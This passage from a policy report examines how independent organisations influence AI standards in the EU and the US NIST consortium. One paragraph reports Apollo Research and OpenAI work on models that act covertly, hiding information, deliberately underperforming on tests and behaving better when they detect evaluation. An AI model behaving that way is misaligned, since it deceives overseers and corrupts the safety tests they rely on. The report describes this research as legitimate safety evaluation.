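- the standard doesn't comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect to publish one within a reasonable time. The Commission then consults the Act's advisory forum, whose members include companies and civil-society groups, and puts its draft to a committee of member-state representatives.

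A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows a harmonised standard. A company that chooses another method must justify it as at least equivalent. Common specifications are clearly meant as a stopgap under the Act, since the Commission must repeal a specification if it later accepts a harmonised standard on the same subject.

Shaw and Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, want them to be the normal route for contested subjects. Their 2025 report, summarised in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, proposes two tracks. Standards bodies would keep the standards that help products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over standards where a provider's interests conflict with other people's,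 or that attract serious political debate. OMB draws a similar line between empirical standards and less objective ones, but it asks only for closer scrutiny of the less objective ones, not for their removal from the standards bodies.

The proposal has no rule for sorting standards into the two tracks, and Yeung and Shaw called for more work on one. Such a rule is needed because almost any AI standard affects somebody whose interests conflict with the provider's, so a strict reading of the proposal would send nearly all of them to the Commission.

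Other independent organisations have suggested partial versions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, proposed common specifications for concerns that harmonised standards miss, and a benchmarking institute for questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. The consumer group ANEC agrees that standards "must not decide fundamental rights" and wants legislators to define the essential requirements. But ANEC sits on these committees and doesn't want to abolish them. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC would strengthen the present system, leave final responsibility with the Commission and give the Commission a permanent multidisciplinary team to check finished standards.

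When JTC 21 was about to miss its August 2025 deadline, Yeung saw a chance for the Commission to step in. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no such plans at that stage, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gap and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards fell short. In October 2026 it proposed a new regulation on standard setting generally. Common specifications would remain a "targeted fallback", according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), while standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively. So the Commission has mostly chosen to improve participation in the committees rather than take the work away from them. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree, and small-business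 groups are already asking for stronger representation, as SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) shows.

### Would officials do better?

Industry groups think the Commission would do the job badly. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* (2025) opposed a separate plan to use common specifications more widely in EU product law. The signatories argued that the standards bodies have the necessary expertise, so the Commission would have to build a parallel structure at public expense. They blamed much of the delay in European standards on the Commission's slow checks, and complained that nobody knew how it would draft a specification or whom it would consult. A few months later, DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) urged the EU not to "redesign what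 already works".

DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies, which would lose influence under such a plan, but others share some of its worries. *Common Specifications*, by the National Board of Trade Sweden, a government agency, also found the drafting procedures unclear and asked for safeguards. *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023), by the Washington think tank ITIF, accused the EU of using common specifications to bypass international standards for AI and other new technologies, so independent organisations don't all oppose the companies. ITIF's argument assumes that the international standards would be adequate, but the Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and rejected it as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management because the standard rests on a different idea of risk.

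The doubts about the Commission's expertise are harder to dismiss. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's draft standards, and the Commission concluded that it had the skills to judge them. But writing a standard takes more knowledge than judging one, and the Commission says that this work requires industry expertise. To write its common specifications, it would probably have to borrow experts from companies and consultancies, some of which already send people to JTC 21.

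If an agency in Brussels made the decisions, lobbyists would turn to it, and it can become as captured as a committee. Public authorities also exclude outsiders when it suits them. CEPS described how governments negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI excluded civil-society groups from the drafting, reportedly at the United States' request. And a public authority pursues the aims of whoever governs. In Washington, that would be an administration whose own testing centre is tasked with opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

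Officials can at least be held responsible. The European Ombudsman can investigate the Commission, but not CEN and CENELEC, which are private. Members of the European Parliament can question a commissioner about a bad specification, and voters can eventually replace the politicians who defended it. This accountability is a considerable advantage in deciding how much discrimination or danger to accept, but it matters much less in deciding how to measure them.

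### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much weight to give democratic control when it makes standards slower or clumsier. But supporters of company leadership, public authority and seats for independent organisations also make different assumptions about four factual questions.

The choice between the two cases depends partly on whether independent organisations add anything that companies and universities don't already supply. If they don't, the companies are right that extra participants mainly slow the work. But if evaluators find dangers that developers missed, or rights groups notice people whom everyone else overlooked, excluding these organisations makes the standard worse even by engineering criteria.

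It also matters whether these organisations' participation changes texts. Comparing successive drafts with the comments on them can help show this, though a change that follows a comment may have had another cause. Changes that companies had resisted would count against the critics' view that seats for these organisations merely lend legitimacy. The critics have a much stronger case if the organisations win only the points that no company minds conceding.

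A think tank that joins a body and loses a vote there can still warn the public, unless its contract forbids it or it stays quiet for fear of losing access. If membership would silence it, it might do more good outside, where it can at least comment on published drafts.

The last dispute is over whether funders steer these organisations. A company that pays for a think tank's work may in effect be represented twice, only once under its own name. A foundation with strong views about AI could gain influence in the same way. Defenders of company leadership can fairly say that everyone knows whom a company's engineer works for.

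## What independent organisations supply that companies and universities do not

It is hard to check an organisation's claim that it influenced a government document, because agencies often credit contributors as a group. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop about AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and "other communities of interest". The ideas for future work include updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cyberattacks. Think tanks may have suggested some of these ideas, but the announcement does not credit anyone in particular.

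The evidence is much stronger when a government document names and uses an organisation's work. Even then, the work supports the case for independent organisations only if companies and universities wouldn't have done it.

### Tests of what models can do

In March 2025, METR published a way to measure how long a task an AI agent can handle. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes 90% of tasks that take a person six minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 10% of those that take ten hours. METR estimated that the best model at the time had a time horizon of about 50 minutes,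 and found that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Governments soon used the idea. In a December 2025 report, Britain's AI Security Institute applied the same kind of measure to hacking and estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by independent scientists with the backing of many governments, drew on METR's own figures. Neither document is a standard, but both gave officials a non-profit's method and not just its opinions.

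The measure also became outdated quickly. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. As models improve, evaluators must keep creating harder tasks and paying experts to spend days on them, which large developers can afford far more easily than independent organisations.

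Companies could have invented the time horizon. They already make tests that governments want, such as Scale's DualChem, and so do universities. When the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they used hacking challenges from Stanford researchers and biology questions from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory. The officials seem to have cared more about whether a test was good and publicly available than about who made it.

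Governments are also building more tests themselves. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. Such data are valuable because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate frontier models. A government with enough skilled staff has less need for outside evaluators, at least for designing tests.

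Independent organisations are harder to replace when they test rival companies' models in the same way, year after year, and publish the results. A developer that ranks itself against its competitors has a reason to choose tasks that favour its own models. Universities don't have that conflict of interest, but academics advance mainly by publishing original research, so they have little incentive to keep running an old test on new models. This routine testing is a large part of METR's work.

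Some experiments need both an independent organisation and the company that develops the model. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published joint work on models that act covertly, for example by hiding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo built tests for this behaviour, and OpenAI trained models to avoid it. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. The researchers also found that models sometimes recognised they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so part of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use. Apollo couldn't have retrained the model itself, so it could do this work only with OpenAI's agreement. Readers would have had less reason to believe OpenAI if it had designed and scored the tests itself.

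When the American consortium launched in 2024, Apollo told NIST that it hoped for a "vibrant ecosystem" of evaluation. METR's time horizon measure and Apollo's work with OpenAI both contribute to that, but neither depended on consortium membership. METR published its method, and governments started using it.

### Biological and security expertise

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety and other partners. Its 322 questions cover virology laboratory problems that people learn to solve at the bench and can't easily look up. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered.

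OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all reported results on the test when releasing models, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 repeats the comparison with experts. In its launch-day statement to NIST in 2024, the Center for AI Safety said it was "dedicated to developing approaches to measure and improve the safety of AI systems". A year later it had helped to produce a measure that developers use. Such statements have rarely been followed by a matching product.

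Most of the knowledge in the test came from academic virologists, who wrote and checked the questions. SecureBio and its partners recruited them, considered what would be dangerous to publish, and restricted access to the questions so that models couldn't memorise the answers. An AI company could have hired the same virologists, but its competitors might not have trusted the result or agreed to use it. A university could also have done this work, but it's not obvious which department would have wanted to.

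Universities are a close substitute for think tanks in policy advice about biological risk. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a biosecurity report of some 200 pages by a Harvard team, covers how to evaluate biological AI systems and where the controls on general-purpose models fall short, with appendices on pending bills and liability. A think tank might have written much the same report. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the project, was President Biden's homeland security adviser, so universities can also offer the government experience that think tanks often gain by recruiting former officials.

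RAND's best-known contribution is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which describes 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone needs to run a copy of the model. It also defines five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth the most capable states. Google DeepMind referred to these levels in its February 2025 safety framework, and a draft of the EU code of practice used the third as a benchmark.

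The levels caught on partly because they gave companies and officials a shared vocabulary. A developer that promises RAND's third level, rather than just "strong security", has said which attackers it expects to stop. Security companies have the skills to write such a scale, and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, runs a company that sells security testing to AI developers. But a seller of security has an interest in making every client look vulnerable, and a developer has an interest in setting the top level close to what it already does. RAND has neither interest, though it does a lot of work for a government that has its own views on security.

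### How to measure uplift

A model can do well on the virology test without helping anybody make a virus. To find out whether it would help, researchers need to measure the uplift it gives people. The draft that CAISSI opened for comment in November 2026 is about measuring uplift. It is the initial public draft of NIST Special Publication 2400-801, so any influence independent organisations have on it will show up in later versions.

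Independent organisations have experience running trials that measure how much AI models help people with a task. Researchers usually divide people at random into two groups, give one group an AI model and the other only the internet, and compare how well they do. Active Site, a biosecurity research group, ran one of the largest such trials in the summer of 2025, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The participants tried harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from genetic material. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

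Those percentages represent about four and five people. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate an overall benefit of about 1.4 times, with a range that included no benefit. The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. People writing guidance on uplift therefore face difficult choices, such as whether to count completed weapons-like projects, which are rare, or smaller steps, which are more common but matter less.

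In 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers carried out on software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason not to assess uplift by asking people whether a model helped them.

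Companies can run these trials too, and they have a large advantage because they can test versions of their models that don't refuse dangerous questions. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that would answer such questions directly. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither difference was statistically significant. An outside group that tests the public version of a model often can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it, unless the developer provides a version without the refusals.

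The developer also has a large stake in the result, because a finding of large uplift could delay a release or oblige it to add expensive safeguards. It can choose a task that hardly anyone completes, recruit too few people and then truthfully report no significant difference. Independent organisations are therefore probably most useful to CAISSI as critics of trial design. University statisticians could do this equally well, but someone would have to persuade them to read the draft before comments close in February 2027.

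### Comments on official guidance

NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models shows how hard it is to trace the effect of a comment. NIST released the first version in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. The second version put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine or other tools. Researchers from Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere had argued for this approach in early 2024, and companies that release their models openly also favoured it. A think tank that asked for the same change could say that NIST had listened, but NIST might have made the change anyway.

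A better method is to code many comments by who wrote them and what they wanted, then compare them with the final text. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) did this for about 30 ordinary American regulations from 1994 to 2001, using almost 1,700 comments. It found that agencies changed rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but found no such influence for other commenters. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

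AI guidance may work differently because it is voluntary, so companies have less to lose, and an agency short of technical staff may welcome a good comment from anyone. But the study gives a reason to doubt claims of influence that independent organisations base on the number or length of their submissions. The same applies to universities, which Yackee and Yackee also classified as non-business.

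An independent organisation's comments are most likely to add something when no company has a reason to make the same point. The Box Commons' request that NIST write its benchmark guidance for underwriters and compliance officers is a modest example. Developers' engineers can read the technical version, so they would be unlikely to think of asking for another.

Governments sometimes ask outsiders for more than comments. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for a report on how to regulate frontier models. Its three leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and two academics, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. They published it in June 2025. When Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, that September, his office presented the law as following the report's recommendations.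 The report clearly had influence, but the universities contributed as much to that as the think tank did, and it came through a governor's commission rather than a seat on a standards body.

### People affected by AI systems

Companies already consult outsiders when they build AI, so a rights group needs to show that it reaches people whom companies don't. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares guidance on consultation with what companies do, using 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, a survey of 130 people who work on AI and interviews with ten of them. The guidance recommended consultation to shift power towards affected communities and anticipate risks, among other reasons. The practitioners mostly consulted people for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with the law.

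The sample was not representative. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and found most of the others through social media. But the result fits the incentives, because a company that sells hiring software has to keep employers happy, and the applicants the software rejects aren't its customers.

Universities don't necessarily do better. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles about software that academics developed with outside participants. In most of the projects, the participants had no power to change the core objectives.

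Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems, has worked with two governments on this problem. In late 2024 it helped Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority run an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries looked for bias in language models. The participants included linguists and sociologists, and they tested the models in their own languages as well as in English. Somebody who has never heard a stereotype about a caste or a region can easily miss it. Singapore published the results in February 2025.

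The American exercise, which Humane Intelligence and NIST held in October 2024, went less well. The teams found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, *Wired* reported in August 2025, and also found that parts of NIST's risk framework were too vague to apply. NIST wrote a report but had not published it when the administration changed, so *Wired* learned about it from people involved. A useful contribution can therefore go unpublished because the agency that received it decides what to publish.

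Companies can do some of this work. The rights group Taraaz wasn't alone in offering multilingual evaluation. At the consortium's launch, the Japanese start-up Citadel AI told NIST that it maintained a free toolkit for testing language models in several languages. Software can check whether a model refuses a dangerous request as reliably in Japanese as in English, but it can't show which harms matter most to the people who suffer them, and an engineer who guesses may be wrong.

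A rights group may also guess wrong about the people it speaks for. UnidosUS has worked with Latino communities for decades and can ask them, but a small research group in Washington that speaks for "the public" may have consulted no more people than a software company has. When an organisation speaks for affected people, its members and its contacts with those people matter much more than its formal independence.

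### Checking whether companies keep their promises

Companies are poorly placed to check their own promises in public. Academics have done some of the best work checking them. In August 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, scored 16 companies on their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. The average score was just over half, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on their promise to protect model weights. The researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero.

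Stanford researchers and their partners have also published several editions of an index of how open AI developers are about their models, so academics sometimes keep up routine work. Scorecards from non-profits can be easier to attack than academic ones. The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in July 2025 and gave none better than a C+. A panel of outside experts assigned the grades, but a company that did badly could still point to the institute's campaigning, which included a 2023 call for a pause in AI development.

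Non-profits have an advantage when checking a company leads to accusing it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties if they don't. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its users' intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

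Whoever was right, somebody had to read a long technical document within days of the release and compare it with an earlier promise by the company. An academic could have done this, but a journal would have taken months to publish the result. A rival developer might have noticed the discrepancy and kept quiet, since its own framework probably contains statements that could expose it to legal action.

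Independent organisations can also check governments. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was using an unpublished framework to evaluate which frontier models could be released. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the records under freedom-of-information law and sued for them, and the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thought they revealed the policy only "very partly". Developers probably knew more about the framework than the public did, but a company that needs a good result for its next model has little reason to take the government to court.

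## The US consortium from 2024 to 2026: who stayed and what members may say

NIST's consortium offers some evidence on whether membership of a government consortium lasts and whether it leaves members free to speak. NIST set up the consortium under President Biden and kept it under President Trump, but with a new name, new aims and a new contract. By October 2026, fewer than half of the independent organisations on the first member list were still members.

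### How organisations got in

NIST announced the consortium in November 2023 and gave organisations 75 days to send a letter of interest. More than 600 did. Over 200 were members at the launch in February 2024, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. NIST kept admitting applicants from the same pool, and by March 2025 it counted more than 280 members, roughly half of all applicants.

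The members worked in five groups, which covered managing the risks of generative AI, identifying AI-made content, evaluating what models can do, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the safety and security of the most powerful models. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland.

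In its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST promised to select organisations with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It kept this rule when it reopened applications in 2026. The rule helps critics of the government or of industry because it gives officials less chance to pick agreeable groups. But officials keep some discretion because NIST still screens applicants and looks for relevant technical skills. The rule also favours organisations that monitor government notices closely and can respond quickly.

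In June 2025, when NIST last updated its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), it was still not accepting new letters from organisations that wanted to join. It did not reissue its invitation until May 2026. It now accepts letters at any time and expects to review them about twice a year.

In both rounds, NIST offered the contract template only to applicants that qualified. A think tank therefore had to apply before finding out what it could publish as a member, though its board might reasonably want to know this before deciding.

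### New terms in 2025 and 2026

NIST changed the contract in March 2025, less than two months after President Trump took office. Smith (2025) reported in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that the agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST also told members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". Under the previous contract, it had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in what models produce.

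Smith, who directs a responsible-AI programme at Berkeley, objected that fairness research is largely measurement. Smith and colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English, including Indian English and African American English. It understood standard American and British English better than the other varieties, and its responses to the others scored 19% worse on stereotyping and 25% worse on demeaning content.

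Researchers can measure political slant in a model's answers too, and the administration was entitled to ask for work on it. It is less clear why a measurement body had to stop asking for skills in one kind of bias to study another. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, noted that the directive was reaching scientists at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

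In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium and widened its scope. The official notice, NIST (2026), tied the change to a Trump executive order of January 2025 and to the AI Action Plan. Members that joined in 2024 to work on safety now belong to a group whose aims, according to NIST's press release, include promoting the use of American AI.

The consortium's work changed less than its name. Of the six new task groups, one will build a toolkit for assessing the risks and effects of AI systems, and another will write templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. The other four cover evaluation science, chemical and biological security, intelligence analysis and zero drafts. Rights groups could contribute to several of these task groups.

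They would have more trouble describing their skills on the application. In 2023, NIST listed 17 fields of expertise that members might bring. In October 2026, it listed 11, most of them with "super intelligence" in place of "AI". NIST had removed safety, fairness, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and "socio-technical" methods, which study a system together with the people who use it. It had added only security vulnerabilities. An evaluator such as METR still fits easily under testing methods. A civil-rights group could offer "governance", but the list no longer includes the fields that best described its knowledge.

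### Who stayed

NIST's member list from February 2024 has 224 different entries, and the list it updated on 20 October 2026 has 190. Membership had passed 280 in between, so the consortium shrank by about a third from its known peak, even though NIST was recruiting.

The number of independent organisations depends on the definition used. One workable definition is non-profits whose main work is research, testing or advocacy in the public interest. This excludes universities, trade and professional associations, hospitals, libraries, data suppliers, and contract research institutes such as MITRE and SRI. CSET and RAND are borderline, but they qualify because both publish much policy research under their own names.

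By this rule, the 2024 list has 39 independent organisations, about one in six entries. The 2026 list has 23, about one in eight.

| Type | On both lists | Only on the 2024 list | Only on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, technical groups and policy institutes | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, CNAS, CSET, FAR AI, Federation of American Scientists, Future of Privacy Forum, GovAI, METR, Partnership on AI, RAND, Redwood Research, SaferAI, UL Research Institutes | Accel AI Institute, AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Allen Institute for AI, CivAI, EleutherAI Institute, ForHumanity, Humane Intelligence, Institute for Progress, Responsible AI Institute, SecureBio | Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), Future of Life Institute, The Future Society |
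| Rights, labour and community groups | Center for Democracy and Technology, Hispanic Tech and Telecommunications Partnership, National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI | AFL-CIO Technology Institute, AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, Data & Society, Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), EqualAI, Free Software Foundation, LA Tech4Good, Leadership Conference Education Fund, Taraaz, UnidosUS | Black in AI, World Privacy Forum |

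Of the 39 independent organisations on the 2024 list, 18 remain (46%). Of the 185 other entries, which include companies and universities, 117 remain (63%). Accenture, Databricks, Hugging Face, Visa and Wells Fargo are missing from the later list, as are Stanford and Princeton. If independent organisations had stayed at the same rate as the other members, about 25 would remain, seven more than do now. Reclassifying a few borderline cases would shrink that gap noticeably.

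The difference between the two rows of the table is much larger. Fourteen of the 24 evaluators, technical groups and policy institutes stayed (58%), which is close to the rate for companies and universities. Only four of the 15 rights, labour and community groups stayed. If each of those 15 had been as likely to stay as a company or university, the chance of four or fewer staying would have been about 1 in 200. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the names were known before anyone sorted them into rows. Still, many groups would have to be reclassified for the pattern to disappear.

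NIST gives no reasons on either list, so the lists don't show whether the rights groups left in protest at the new terms or NIST pushed them out. There are also several more ordinary explanations.

Some members no longer exist in the same form. Benefits Data Trust, which helped people claim public benefits, closed in 2024. Deloitte bought the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and Cisco bought the AI security company Robust Intelligence, so those two names left the member list, though both buyers remained members. Others may never have fully joined. In 2024, NIST marked five entries as provisional members, including the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the research arm of America's largest federation of trade unions. Three of the five are missing from the later list.

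Paperwork could explain many more absences. Existing members didn't have to reapply in 2026, but they had to sign an amendment to their contract. NIST emailed drafts to all original members with active agreements and advised anyone who hadn't received one to search their inboxes. An organisation could be missing because its lawyers were slow, because the email went to someone who had left, or because the consortium had been quiet so long that nobody thought the form was worth signing. Small community groups have fewer lawyers than banks, so this might explain part of the pattern in the table.

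NIST's lists contain errors. The 2024 list includes Humane Intelligence twice, and the 2026 list gives the health insurer Kaiser and the accounting firm KPMG as a single entry.

The consortium has lost some of the knowledge that justified including independent organisations. SecureBio, which helped make the virology test that leading developers use, is no longer a member, even though NIST is restarting the task group on biological security. Humane Intelligence, which ran a public testing exercise with NIST in 2024, and Taraaz, which had offered to evaluate models in several languages, are no longer members either. These groups can still comment on NIST's drafts, but they have no part in writing the zero drafts.

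More than 50 entries appear only on the later list. Most are companies and universities, including the defence contractors Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX. Five are independent organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so NIST evidently hasn't excluded groups that want to slow the industry down. Some of the five may have joined in 2024 under the old terms, since NIST kept admitting members after it published the first list.

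### What members may say

The 2026 amendment also limits what members may say in public about the consortium. NIST's FAQs of July 2026 include one approved text, in which a member states that it is collaborating with NIST to establish "a new measurement science", notes that NIST doesn't endorse any product, and tells readers where to find the official notices. NIST writes that "any further public statements should not be made" and promises "appropriate action" against members that make them, though members may repost NIST's own announcements.

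In 2024, NIST itself published dozens of enthusiastic statements about the consortium, including one from Elizabeth Barnes of METR, who was "very excited to support the Consortium's efforts". Members later asked NIST whether they could say on LinkedIn that they were excited to join.

Members also mentioned the consortium freely in their own documents. Murray's *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* gave the agency GovAI's views on its draft and mentioned in passing that GovAI "is part of" the consortium. Read literally, the 2026 terms would require GovAI to replace this remark with the approved text.

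There is a reasonable case for some limit. Most members are companies, and a start-up that advertises its place in a NIST consortium can easily lead customers to think the government has approved its product. The limit also applies to large developers as well as their critics. But a think tank has no product to promote, and public statements are a large part of its work, so it gives up much more than a software company does by accepting the same rule.

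### How far clearance reaches

Under a second restriction in the FAQs, a member that plans to publish "an external piece, such as an Op-Ed" should send NIST the draft, and the agency's public affairs office will help to "review and clear" it. NIST doesn't explain in the FAQs which pieces this covers, how long a review takes, on what grounds it can refuse or whether a member can appeal.

If a policy analyst at a member think tank writes an opinion piece describing a disagreement in a task group, the rule almost certainly covers it. The rule probably doesn't cover a piece opposing the sale of advanced chips to China, because NIST introduces its restrictions as limits on statements about the consortium, and it would be extraordinary for a measurement agency to review everything that consortium members write about AI. A piece criticising a NIST draft that the consortium had no part in is hard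 to judge, and a cautious lawyer might advise the analyst to submit it for review. Even a friendly review could take two weeks, and by then a newspaper might no longer want the piece.

The contract would presumably settle the matter, but NIST provides the template only to qualifying applicants. The nearest public guide is a sample agreement that NIST prepared in 2026 for another consortium, which works on measuring the nutrition and safety of food. It contains an approved text much like the one for AI, but as a permission, since members "may" use it without further approval. The only explicit limit on other publicity is that neither side may use the other's name in advertising or promotional material without written approval. The sample has no general rule about opinion pieces, but it requires members to keep research results confidential until NIST and the group have published them together.

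If the AI agreement started from the same template, it has since been made stricter. In its FAQs, NIST treats the approved text as the most a member may say about the consortium, whereas a food laboratory can treat its own version as convenient wording.

The food agreement also shows how much control NIST can have over a consortium:

- NIST's manager has final authority over all decisions, though members sit on a steering committee.
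- NIST can propose new terms at any time, and every member under the standard contract must accept the same ones.
- If a member doesn't sign an amendment by NIST's deadline, NIST can end its membership immediately.
- Either side can leave without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice.

Under terms like these, an organisation keeps its seat only as long as the agency wants it to. One that objected to a new restriction on speech could refuse to sign, but it would then lose its seat and any influence over the work. The food agreement does preserve employees' legal rights to speak to Congress and to report wrongdoing to an inspector general, which is a useful safeguard. An AI researcher covered by the same clause could still take a serious concern to Congress, though not to a newspaper.

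A broad clearance rule might not survive a challenge in court. In 2013, the US Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy against prostitution. The court held that the government may set conditions that define a programme it pays for, but may not use them to control what groups say outside that programme. By that reasoning, the government could probably restrict what members say about the consortium's private discussions, but it is doubtful that it could require clearance for every article they write about AI policy. It is uncertain how a court would treat a research agreement under which the law bars the government from paying its partners.

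Members have kept talking about AI policy. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. In November, one of its staff, Caroline Siegel Singh, spoke to the Associated Press for an article about White House influence over CAISSI and called for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy. The federation was on NIST's member list when both appeared. This is some evidence that the rule is narrow in practice, though someone at the federation may have asked NIST for clearance first.

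The effect on criticism of the consortium itself is probably greater, and outsiders can't easily detect it because the critical articles would never be written. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that an outsider on a standards committee could at least raise the alarm, but a consortium member that does so without clearance appears to break its contract. The clearance requirement is harder on advocates than on evaluators. METR can publish its measurements of models without mentioning the consortium, but a civil-rights group that loses an argument in a task group has few ways to apply pressure other than complaining publicly.

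Because the contract must name every participant, members also take longer to bring in help. A new team member can't start until NIST has returned a signed amendment, and NIST planned to finish its current round of contract changes before starting on these amendments. A think tank that lost its only biosecurity expert in August might have gone without one in the task group for months.

### Results that only members see

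Limits on members' speech would matter less if NIST reported fully on the consortium's work. NIST promised in the consortium's founding notice that the work would be "open and transparent". But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that, by May 2026, the agency hadn't publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and it was unclear what the group had been doing.

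FedScoop slightly overstated the case, since NIST had published a summary of the December 2024 meeting. NIST also issued several guidance documents on AI while the consortium existed. Members may well have improved them, but outsiders cannot tell without minutes or drafts showing who suggested what.

NIST promises less in the October 2026 version of its invitation than it did in 2023. It repeats much of the earlier wording, including calling the consortium a "hub for interested parties", but omits the words "open and transparent". It also says that members will receive the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes. Since members may not describe these activities publicly in their own words, the public will learn about them only if NIST publishes the information.

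This secrecy also weakens the rivalry between watchdogs that Ayres and Braithwaite relied on. EPIC and Data & Society are plausible rivals to the rights groups still in the consortium, but they can't judge how well those groups are doing without knowing what positions the groups took. The zero drafts are an exception, because standards bodies and outside readers will eventually see the text.

### The testing centre and the White House

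The consortium was set up to support CAISSI, so its members have an interest in the centre's future. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but control has been moving towards the White House.

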